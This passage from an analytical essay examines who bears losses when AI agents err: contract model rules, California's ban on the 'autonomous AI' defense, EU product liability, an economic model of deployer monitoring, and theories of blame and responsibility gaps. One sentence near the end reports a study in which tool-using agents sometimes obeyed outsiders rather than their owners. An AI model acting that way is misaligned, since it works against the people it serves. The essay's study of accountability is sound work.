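The European Law Institute's 2025 rules, *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, are gentler because they protect consumers. They cover AI tools that shop or contract for individuals, and are only a model for legislation. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes article 22, under which a consumer may not be bound when a digital assistant departs from reasonable expectations. This could help the pizza customer from the earlier example, even if the order for twelve pizzas did not look absurd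 to the restaurant. Under article 6, suppliers must also let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely.

If article 22 applies even when the restaurant had no way of knowing about the malfunction, the restaurant could be left with twelve unwanted pizzas. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the European Law Institute's webinar. She also suggested that some of the liability rules for suppliers were too heavy, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions could hold back innovation. But there is a good reason to treat a consumer more leniently than a company, because a consumer can do little to improve the assistant, while its supplier can test and repair it. Under the rules, suppliers can also be liable to third parties, which could move the loss from the restaurant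 to the business best placed to prevent another malfunction.

For deals between businesses, ELI and UNCITRAL are preparing contract terms that companies could adopt without waiting for legislation. Version 7, dated May 28, 2026, is a working draft that ELI has not approved. It comes from Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. Its basic rule makes the user of a system bear the legal effects of what the system does. The parties can then choose an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which the draft defines in three alternative ways:

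- an action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the kind of system and its purposes under the contract
- an action that departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set for the system, in accordance with the contract.

The choice could decide who pays for the oversized foam order. For example, the chair company and the foam supplier might have a contract for upholstery materials that sets no maximum order and lets each side choose its own software settings. The company sets its agent's limit at $50,000 an order, but the agent orders $70,000 of foam.

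The contract-based definition binds the company to the order, because the contract is for buying foam and the order broke none of its terms. The reasonableness definition would probably bind the company too, since a $70,000 order is not unusual for a furniture maker. But the settings-based definition would release the company, because the order broke the limit in the company's own settings, even though the supplier never saw that limit.

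The ranking reverses if the agent places two hundred separate $49,000 orders in one night, each within the limit. The company could still argue that the agent had departed from its objectives, but it would have a much better chance of escaping responsibility for the orders under the reasonableness definition.

The settings-based definition is the riskiest for a supplier, because the supplier's rights then depend on the company's private instructions. An optional term in the draft partly protects against this by requiring each side to make its settings match any parameters in the contract, so a supplier could insist that the contract state a maximum order size. Another optional term denies the "unexpected outcome" exception to a party that uses a system the contract doesn't permit, and makes that party cover the other's losses.

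### A contract term that permits asymmetric ratification

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer four versions of the attribution term, and the parties' choice determines what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest, the company does not bear the legal effects of the action. It gets no express right to keep unexpected outcomes that benefit it, so this version should be the most even-handed. In another, the company must notify the supplier and ask it to review the action. The order loses its effect only if both agree, so a supplier that would lose money can refuse.

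The third version, option C, explicitly allows asymmetric ratification. An unexpected action does not bind the company unless the company chooses to accept it, and the company must promptly notify the supplier of its acceptance or refusal. The supplier has no matching choice. Under this term and the settings-based definition, the company could keep its profitable oversized orders and refuse the rest without breaching the contract.

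The fourth version binds the company unless it promptly gives notice of refusal. For an attentive company, the result is still almost the same, because it can object to the bad orders and say nothing about the good ones. But a company that isn't watching its software will be stuck with the losses, so this version at least rewards monitoring.

Prompt notice limits how long the company can watch the market, but the draft does not define "prompt", and a program can compare an order with current prices in seconds. Two businesses with similar bargaining power may still reasonably agree to such a term, since the supplier can charge more for foam if it knows that some orders may be cancelled. That protection is weaker on an online marketplace, where the platform may write the terms and a small supplier can only accept or refuse them.

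### California's ban on blaming the AI

All these rules concern contracts. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no contract with the company behind the software, and so needs a different kind of protection if the company disowns what its system did. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) provides one by adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

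Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Neither the developer nor the deployer can therefore use that defense.

Legislators were barring a defense that had rarely worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with it, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but acknowledged that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. An injured person who sues for negligence still has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury.

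Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted law expressly allows evidence on all three.

A bill analysis from the California Legislature uses the example of a navigation system, made by a hypothetical XYZ Corp., that accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian's claim succeeds if XYZ's design or testing was flawed, whatever the AI "decided". XYZ cannot answer that the software chose to accelerate, but it has other arguments:

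- **Causation:** a mechanical fault made the car accelerate, and the software had nothing to do with it.
- **Foreseeability:** no reasonable company would have anticipated this behavior, even after proper testing.
- **Comparative fault:** a mapping company supplied bad data, or the driver ignored a warning, and should bear part of the blame.

Comparative fault could reduce what XYZ pays without reducing what the pedestrian receives, if the mapping company can pay its share. In California, each defendant at fault can generally owe all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The law refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", which presumably excludes the AI, so XYZ could not ask a jury to assign 40% of the blame to its own software.

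The forbidden defense, "the AI did it by itself," is most likely to return as the claim that "nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do." Both may rest on the same evidence, and courts will have to decide when the second only restates the first. It would be sensible to ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. XYZ may not have foreseen this particular burst of speed, but any maker of driving software can foresee that it will sometimes accelerate at the wrong moment. XYZ would also gain little by skipping tests to avoid learning of the risk, because the question is what a reasonable company would have known.

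No court appears to have interpreted the section yet, and it is unclear how much it would help the foam supplier. The words "harm to the plaintiff" might cover a lost sale, but the chair company would argue that its program lacked authority, and the law doesn't mention authority.

### Product liability in the European Union

European legislators have concentrated on the manufacturer. EU member states have until December 9, 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will apply to products put on the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can presume either point when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. Manufacturers cannot exclude this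 liability to the injured person by contract.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses such as the foam supplier's, and a deployer that only uses an AI system is not normally liable under it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. Fault-based claims still depend mainly on each country's own law.

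## An economic model of disowning losses and its effect on monitoring

The share of the harm its software does to others that a deployer pays for may range from none to all, depending on the liability rule and the contract. A small model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how that share could affect monitoring.

On each job, an AI agent either earns its deployer G = 100, or earns nothing and costs other people L = 400. The chance of a loss depends on m, the amount the deployer spends on monitoring:

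q(m) = 0.2 · exp(−m/10)

With no monitoring, the agent fails on one job in five. Every 7 or so spent on monitoring halves the chance of failure, so the first checks prevent the most failures.

The deployer pays a share s of any loss. If s = 1 it pays for everything, and if s = 0 it has disowned the harm completely. Each failure costs it the 100 it would have earned plus its share of the 400, so its average payoff is

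G − q(m)(G + sL) − m

The deployer should keep adding monitoring until one more unit saves it exactly one unit in expected failures. That happens when q(m)(G + sL)/10 = 1, which gives

m = 10 · ln(0.02(G + sL))

| Deployer's share of loss (s) | Monitoring (m) | Chance of loss (q) | Deployer's payoff | Average loss left with others | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 2% | 67.0 | 0 | 67.0 |
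| 0.25 | 13.9 | 5% | 76.1 | 15.0 | 61.1 |
| 0 | 6.9 | 10% | 83.1 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

A deployer that disowns the whole loss gains about 16 a job and leaves other people with a cost of 40. Making it pay a quarter of the loss adds 18 to total value, while making it pay the other three-quarters adds only about 6 more. Even a modest remedy, such as a refund policy that covers some of the harm, could therefore improve monitoring a good deal.

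A deployer that pays for none of the harm still does some monitoring, because it earns nothing from a failed job. That incentive disappears if the action that causes the harm also produces the gain, as when a chatbot closes sales by making false promises. If the deployer keeps the gain of 100 whether or not harm occurs, it spends 20.8 on monitoring when it bears the whole loss, 6.9 when it bears a quarter, and nothing once its share falls to an eighth.

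Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build the closest published model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Each deployer in the model bears a fraction of the social cost of unverified AI work. Deployers spend less on verification as that fraction falls, and nothing when it reaches zero. The paper also finds that deployers should check more when they run more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned.

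If better alignment lowers the agent's failure rate without monitoring to 5% of jobs in the illustration, a fully liable deployer cuts its monitoring spending from 23.0 to 9.2, and a deployer that disowns all losses stops monitoring. But the gap in total value between the two shrinks from 24 to about 6. Better models would make disowning less harmful to the public, even though some deployers would stop monitoring.

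### What sets the deployer's share

A company can also escape part of a loss by being too poor to pay for it, a case Shavell (1986) analyzes in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, which corresponds to s = 0.3. Under strict liability, where an injurer is liable for any harm it causes, Shavell finds that the poorest injurers take no care and that care then rises with assets.

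A negligence rule works better because an injurer that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose a court excuses any deployer that spends 23.0 on monitoring. A deployer that spends this much earns 75.0 per job. A careless deployer that would pay a quarter of the loss earns 76.1, so it stays careless. If it would pay more than about 31% of the loss, it earns more by taking care. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the court has to know how much care is right and how much the deployer took. Both are hard to establish for a new kind of software.

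A company that disowns a loss is in a better position than one that can't pay, because it keeps its assets. Even a rich company can bear a very small share of a loss if it has a good disclaimer. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a 2026 paper on AI legal services, notes that many providers are young companies that both have little money and limit their liability by contract.

Some evidence supports the prediction about poor injurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they might cause. It is reasonable to infer that companies that can pay but are excused by contract also take less care, since they have the same incentive.

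Insurance could restore the incentive to monitor, but such companies have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne. Shavell (2005) therefore considers compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements. Insurance helps most when the insurer can observe the company's precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has almost as little reason to monitor as one that disowns its losses.

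The share also depends on whether a victim can find the deployer. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that launches a swarm of AI agents to speed up an internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents broke into a defense contractor's network. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the plan. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs a way to tie every AI action to a human principal.

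If victims can trace only one loss in four, a deployer that would otherwise pay in full expects to bear a 0.25 share of the losses. Shavell's 2008 survey describes the standard correction, which is to multiply damages by four in the cases that succeed. In the illustration, the deployer would owe 1,600 for a loss of 400, which restores its incentive to monitor only if it can pay that much.

The illustration has a single deployer, but several companies may be able to prevent the same failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies an older result from the economics of accidents, that any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

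### Choosing a riskier system

A deployer also decides which system to use. Suppose one system earns a sure 10 on each job. Another has an even chance of earning 100 or causing a loss of 120 to other people. The second system loses 10 on average, so a deployer that pays for all the harm will choose the first.

A deployer that can disown the losses makes an average of 50 from the second system, so it chooses that one. If it pays a share s of the loss, it makes 50 − 60s, which is more than 10 whenever s is below two-thirds. A deployer that pays for half of the harm therefore still picks the system that does more harm than good. Paying a quarter of the loss was enough to repair most of the damage to monitoring, but it would not change this choice.

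Shavell's 1986 article gives a similar example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it is a bad idea, because the utility can lose only what it owns.

A negligence rule corrects this problem less well than it corrects poor monitoring. In Shavell's analysis, a careful injurer isn't liable for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much of a risky activity to undertake. A court could treat choosing the second system as careless in itself, since a safer one was available. That would be easy if the odds for both systems were known, but much harder if the deployer had chosen an ambitious agent over a simpler one and nobody had measured how often either failed.

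### When watching less can pay

The calculations so far assume that monitoring doesn't affect the deployer's share of the loss. In practice, logs and test results can help a victim prove a claim. If the share rises with monitoring, it becomes s(m), and the effect of one more unit of monitoring on the deployer's payoff is

−q′(m)(G + s(m)L) − 1 − q(m)s′(m)L

The first term is the saving from fewer failures, and the 1 is the cost of monitoring. The last term is the extra liability from creating better evidence.

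If a deployer's share of the losses starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each unit of monitoring, it will spend only 4.4 on monitoring, compared with 6.9 if its share stayed at zero. If the share rises by two points per unit, the deployer does best by not monitoring at all. The agent then fails on 20% of jobs, the deployer makes 80, other people lose 80, and the total value is zero. Trying to hold the deployer responsible in this way is worse than letting it disown all the losses, because it can avoid responsibility by not monitoring.

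Bajtelsmit and Thistle, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, study the same trade-off: information reduces the expected cost of accidents but also increases exposure to liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains how that exposure could arise in an AI case. US courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. A plaintiff can get both the probability and the size from an AI system's internal risk assessments. The paper argues that failing to test a system against attack would also be strong evidence of carelessness, so remaining ignorant is not always safer.

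*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep those records. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the Pinto fuel tank case, in which Ford's internal communications about risk helped the plaintiffs win. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same behavior in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper sees no reason to expect AI to be different.

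The incentive affects the kind of monitoring as well as the amount. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder, from policing measures, which make detection and punishment more likely. It concludes that strict liability can work well for prevention but has "perverse effects" on policing. A deployer in this position might buy a filter that blocks bad outputs but keep no logs. The filter stops the failures its designers expected, but engineers usually need logs to discover the others.

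Arlen and Kraakman favor high penalties, with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report wrongdoing. Arlen later told Corporate Crime Reporter that strict liability for employees' acts "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate". Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring within it. This work mostly concerns people who break the law on purpose, and catching them is valuable partly because it deters others. Punishment doesn't deter an AI program, but the company that runs it still decides whether to keep records.

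Ignorance also helps a company keep its choice between ratifying and repudiating. Ratification requires knowledge, so a company that reviews every order must object soon or risk appearing to approve. If it doesn't review them, it can say months later that it never knew.

Courts limit this tactic. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) describes *Metropolitan Club v. Hopper* (1927), in which a club's secretary ordered restaurant supplies without authority. The club regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them, so the court did not allow it to deny that the secretary was its agent. A company is in much the same position if its purchasing software emails it a daily list of orders and nobody opens the emails. But if the company had switched the emails off, the supplier could not show that it had ignored them.

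The doctrine of willful blindness can cover some of those cases. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies this test to a firm that could find suspicious transactions with a simple search of its logs, but whose senior manager tells the compliance team to run no new searches until the next audit. That instruction would arguably be evidence of willful blindness. A firm that never installed logs and says they cost too much would be much harder to hold liable under this test, because it may have had no particular suspicion.

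A better answer for such firms is to count missing records against them. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would hold the provider of an AI agent responsible for failing to keep required logs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets a court presume a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

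Such a rule reverses the last term in the formula. Suppose a deployer with no monitoring pays for the whole loss, and each unit of monitoring reduces its share by two percentage points because the records help its defense. It will spend 21.1 on monitoring, and total value will be 66.8, almost the maximum. The deployer pays only 58% of the losses but monitors nearly as much as if it paid for all of them. This works only if the deployer keeps honest records and a court gives credit for the monitoring itself. Otherwise, a deployer could get the discount by keeping logs that nobody uses.

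### Reputation, prices and other people's precautions

One objection to the whole model is that customers and suppliers can punish a company that disowns its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues sensibly count reputational penalties as part of a deployer's exposure. If each failure costs a deployer 100 in lost business, it will monitor as though it paid a quarter of the loss, even with no legal liability.

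Bad publicity can cost a company more than the harm it did. In the illustration, a deployer that expects to lose twice the amount of the harm spends 28.9 on monitoring, and total value falls to 65.5, a much smaller drop than if it bore none of the harm. This comparison would not hold for an agent that was barely worth using, because the extra liability might lead its deployer to abandon it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* raises a related concern, that relying on liability alone could make firms too cautious about new technology.

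But a company's reputation suffers only if people find out, so concern about reputation can also discourage record-keeping. It gives little protection to a victim who cannot tell which company's agent was responsible.

Repeat dealing has a similar limit. If a foam supplier's business is worth $15,000 to the chair company, the company won't give it up to escape a $5,000 order, but it may to escape a $20,000 loss. The threat of losing a supplier therefore works best against small, frequent repudiations and does little to prevent rare, large ones. It also doesn't protect a pedestrian who never expected to deal with the company.

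Prices may be a stronger safeguard. As Shavell's 2008 survey explains, customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller the right incentive to make it safe even without liability. In the illustration, suppliers who can see how much a deployer monitors could likewise charge in advance for the losses it will leave with them. The deployer then pays for the whole loss through the prices it pays suppliers, and chooses to spend 23.0 on monitoring whatever the terms of its contract.

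Suppliers usually can't see how much the deployer monitors. If they know only that it disowns its losses, they will expect a 10% failure rate and charge 40 a job. Monitoring more wouldn't lower that price, so the deployer continues to spend 6.9 on it. Its payoff falls to 43.1, below the 67.0 it would make if it could credibly promise to pay for all the harm. An honest deployer therefore has a good reason to offer a warranty.

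Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by selling outcomes they stand behind once failure costs them real money. They predict that without that pressure, AI services will become a "lemons market", in which buyers cannot tell careful providers from reckless ones and cheap, unchecked services drive out the others.

Rasmusen also points out that parties can normally replace a bad legal rule with a better contract term, but that this is difficult when the unreliable agent negotiates the contract. A supplier gains little from a buyer's promise to honor unauthorized orders if the buyer's purchasing software had no authority to make that promise. The two companies would need to agree on it beforehand, which is often possible for large businesses but usually not for occasional customers.

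The best economic argument against always making the deployer pay is that suppliers can take precautions too. Suppose a deployer that bears the full loss spends 23.0 on monitoring, which leaves a 2% chance of failure. The supplier could halve that chance by confirming each order, which would cost 1 and reduce the expected loss by 5. But if the deployer will compensate the supplier in full, the supplier has no reason to confirm orders.

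Splitting the loss doesn't solve this, because each side then has only part of the incentive it should have. Rasmusen prefers to put the loss on whichever side could have avoided the mistake with less effort or expense. That is usually the principal, who selects and instructs the agent, but sometimes the seller can see that something is wrong. In one example, a seller lists a refrigerator for $400, and a buyer's agent offers $700 for slightly faster delivery. The seller should suspect that the agent is exceeding its authority, so the principal is not bound. If the agent offered $450, the mistake would not be obvious, and Rasmusen's approach would make the principal pay.

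Checking an agent's authority has traditionally been slow and annoying for both sides. Rasmusen discusses a bank that lent $250,000 to Antigua's ambassador to the United Nations, supposedly to refurbish the embassy. One judge said that foreign governments would not welcome questions about what their ambassadors may borrow. The automated checks that Desai and Riedl propose would cost suppliers almost nothing. Rasmusen's principle would then put more of the loss on suppliers that didn't check, but a deployer that kept its spending limit private would still have to pay.

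## What accountability scholars say about blaming the machine

A deployer pays less when its victims cannot tell whom to blame. In the 1990s, long before companies used AI agents, philosophers and social scientists were already studying how blame becomes unclear. Much of their work concerns who should answer for a harm, which is separate from who should pay for it. For example, an insurer can pay a patient's claim in full without anyone at the hospital explaining what went wrong.

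### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) revised the barriers for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data.

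With "many hands", so many people worked on the system that the cause of a harm is hard to find. Calling errors "bugs" hides the fault, because developers can present them as a natural hazard of software. Blaming the computer shifts blame from the person at fault to a thing that cannot be at fault, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Under "ownership without liability", a company claims strong property rights in its software but denies responsibility for what the software does, usually in terms that customers accept by opening a package or clicking a button.

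Ownership without liability comes closest to asymmetric ratification, since the company keeps the income and refuses the losses. But the company does this through terms it writes in advance for every customer, whereas a company that ratifies selectively decides after seeing how each transaction turns out.

Blaming the computer often works because the computer did play a part. Nissenbaum observed that once people have one explanation for an error, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". If the chair company tells its foam supplier that the purchasing software placed the order, that is true, but it leaves out who connected the software to the company's account and why nothing stopped the order at $50,000.

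Machine learning gives developers a new version of the "bugs" excuse. Suppose they promise that a tumor detector will be right 94% of the time, and it is. When it misses a patient's tumor, they can reply that it performed as promised. If the patient objects that average accuracy doesn't justify missing their tumor, the developers can call the miss a bug. Cooper and colleagues warn that a company can alternate between these excuses indefinitely. They answer that the error rate results from human decisions, including the decision that 94% was good enough and the decision about whether a doctor would recheck scans the software had cleared.

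The problem of many hands has also grown, because companies now build products on models that other companies trained. But Cooper and colleagues see tracing a harm through this chain as a technical problem that engineers can address, and their view supports the record-keeping rules that some legal scholars want. They also favor strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, though a company could still pay without explaining its actions.

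### When the nearest person takes the blame

Companies can also blame the person using the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Aviation rules show how this can happen without anyone planning it. In the United States, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. Yet research on automation has found that people are bad at taking over suddenly, and that their skills fade when a machine does most of the flying. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. Elish applies this analysis to Air France Flight 447, which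 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board.

Operators in a moral crumple zone may still have made mistakes. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, reports suggested that the safety driver might have been looking at a phone. But investigators found that Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features did not work while that software was driving. The local police chief had already said that Uber was probably not at fault.

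Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. This suggests that AI contracts requiring human review may expose reviewers to blame, since someone who saw a bad order and clicked "approve" is much easier to blame than someone who never saw it, even if the reviewer had four hundred orders to check that day.

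### Agency laundering, and a hospital that does both

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a way for an organization to avoid explaining its own choices. They compare it to money laundering, in which criminals hide illegal cash by mixing it with legitimate income. An organization launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
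2. It gives a tool, a process or other people a causal role in those decisions.
3. It presents them, openly or by implication, as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures its own part in causing the results.
5. It therefore fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

Their first example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, and then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. If she had appointed the committee because she believes departments should be run democratically, she would not be laundering her agency, even if she had foreseen the same result. She would then have to explain only her decision to appoint it.

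Automating a decision is likewise not enough to count as laundering. Rubel and colleagues think a Wisconsin court avoided laundering in a criminal case by requiring judges who consult a risk score to give independent reasons for the sentence. They are harsher on Houston's school district, which removed many teachers because of low scores from a secret formula. The district defended the formula as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is different from measuring each teacher's contribution to it.

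A hospital could both create a moral crumple zone and launder its agency after the same mistake. Suppose it uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. A woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw, which can be signs of a heart attack, and the software ranks her as low priority. The triage nurse, who has only 40 seconds for each patient, can override the ranking but accepts it. The woman has a heart attack in the waiting room.

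If the hospital concludes that the software worked as designed and the nurse should have overridden it, the nurse is in a moral crumple zone. The nurse had some control, but much less than the managers who decided how many nurses would work the shift.

Now suppose that a month earlier, the managers were short of beds and raised the threshold for an urgent ranking. When the woman's family asks why she had to wait, the hospital replies that a clinically tested system ranks every patient impartially. This is agency laundering because the hospital is responsible for triage, gave the software a part in it, and now vouches for the software in a way that hides the managers' decision. The family will then ask how the software works, when they should be asking about the bed shortage.

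These problems need different remedies. Giving the nurse five minutes per patient would largely remove the crumple zone, but the family would still know nothing about the threshold. Publishing the threshold and the reason for it would end the laundering, even if the threshold was bad. The nurse would still have only 40 seconds, though. A hospital that does neither can tell the family that the software is reliable enough to trust while telling the nurse that a competent professional would have known not to trust it.

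Blaming the nurse also puts the incentive to prevent harm in the wrong place. The nurse can be more careful, but cannot test the software, lower the threshold or hire a colleague.

Laundering and asymmetric ratification can occur separately. A hospital that fully compensates the family has still laundered its agency if it hides the managers' decision. A company engages in asymmetric ratification without laundering if it openly writes to a supplier, "Our software exceeded its authority, and we are refusing this order because the price has fallen."

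### Whether learning systems leave a responsibility gap

An organization may sometimes be right that nobody is to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they cannot control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible for any defect.

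A machine that keeps learning after its sale can change its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

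The obvious reply is that somebody chose to deploy the machine. Another of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop and injures a child. Rubel and colleagues argue that a manufacturer that didn't fully test whether the toy could knock over a toddler has a lot to explain about its decision to sell it. If the manufacturer answers that machine learning made the injury unforeseeable, that answer may itself be agency laundering. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky elevator without proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter and suggests that there may have been no safer kind to sell.

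The reply is most convincing when the general kind of harm is known in advance. Matthias also discusses software for diagnosing lung cancer, whose designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Nobody can predict which healthy patient will get a false alarm, but a clinic knows that some will. Matthias points out that such software is meant for places with no experienced pathologist to check the result, but even there, the clinic could warn patients that a positive result is uncertain.

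Surprise at what a machine does becomes a weaker excuse as people gain experience with the technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than expected. The programmer's surprise might have been some excuse when worms were new, but it would not be one now. A company that deploys a chatbot in 2026 can hardly be surprised that it sometimes makes things up.

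Some harms will still surprise a deployer that tested carefully and warned everyone. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* notes that some philosophers doubt whether such cases are responsibility gaps or simply accidents. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the amount required to satisfy strong intuitions. By that definition, an injury to a child probably leaves a gap, but the loss of a rover in a Martian sandstorm does not, because hardly anyone thinks someone must be held responsible for it.

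Even if nobody were to blame for a harm, that would not settle who should pay for it. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability doesn't depend on blame. A company that says "nobody could have known" has given a reason not to condemn it, but it still needs a separate reason for leaving the loss with the victim.

Disowning an AI system's statements may also make them less useful. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue that if there is a responsibility gap, there is also a "testimony gap", because asserting something is an action that requires moral agency. By that reasoning, a company that insists nobody is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers gives them a reason not to believe the chatbot.

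*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap "a mirage". It argues that AI systems built to optimize a goal cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Lightning cannot bear responsibility either, and that doesn't make somebody responsible for every strike. The paper also holds operators responsible for verifying what a system produces, which could put them back in a moral crumple zone unless they have the time and information to do it.

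*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position and offers a formal proof that accountability in groups of humans and AI agents is impossible under specified conditions. Deployers could treat this result as a warning about which systems not to build. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace the disagreement to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. If they are right, better AI will not resolve it.

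AI agents make the practical problem harder whatever the answer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and other tools, and found that the agents sometimes obeyed people other than their owners. The owner is the natural person to blame, but the outsider who gave the instruction and the company that trained the model also contributed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep trusting it after its owner is gone. Somebody chose to deploy the AI, but that is little help to a person who unfairly loses a case years later.

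### Why individuals often get the reverse

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued that people who use a language model may deserve full blame for bad text but little credit for good text. Credit for an essay usually depends on skill and effort, and the model has supplied much of both. Blame for publishing a falsehood requires only that the writer could have checked it and didn't.

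Organizations can keep the gains of AI actions while disowning the harms mainly because they don't need praise to benefit. A student wants a good grade as recognition of ability, and may lose that recognition by admitting that a chatbot wrote the essay. An insurer that uses a chatbot to write letters wants lower costs, and it keeps the savings no matter who gets credit for the writing.

The student is also easier to hold to account than the insurer. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose work Cooper and colleagues draw on, defines accountability as an enforceable obligation to explain oneself to a "forum", which can ask questions and pass judgment. A teacher is a forum for a student, whose name is the only one on the essay. Many people contribute to an insurer's misleading letter, and the customer who gets it usually can't compel any of them to explain it.

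The contrast has exceptions. A freelance copywriter keeps the fee for an article that a model mostly wrote. A famous company may also suffer more from one bad chatbot answer than a student would from a bad essay.

An organization can also gain this advantage at its own employees' expense. If the triage software spots a heart attack that the nurse would have missed, the hospital can praise its new system. If the software misses one, the hospital can ask why the nurse didn't override it. Shifting blame to the nurse, who gets no credit when the software succeeds, lets the hospital take that credit without answering for the failures.

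### Reading blame as a diagnostic signal

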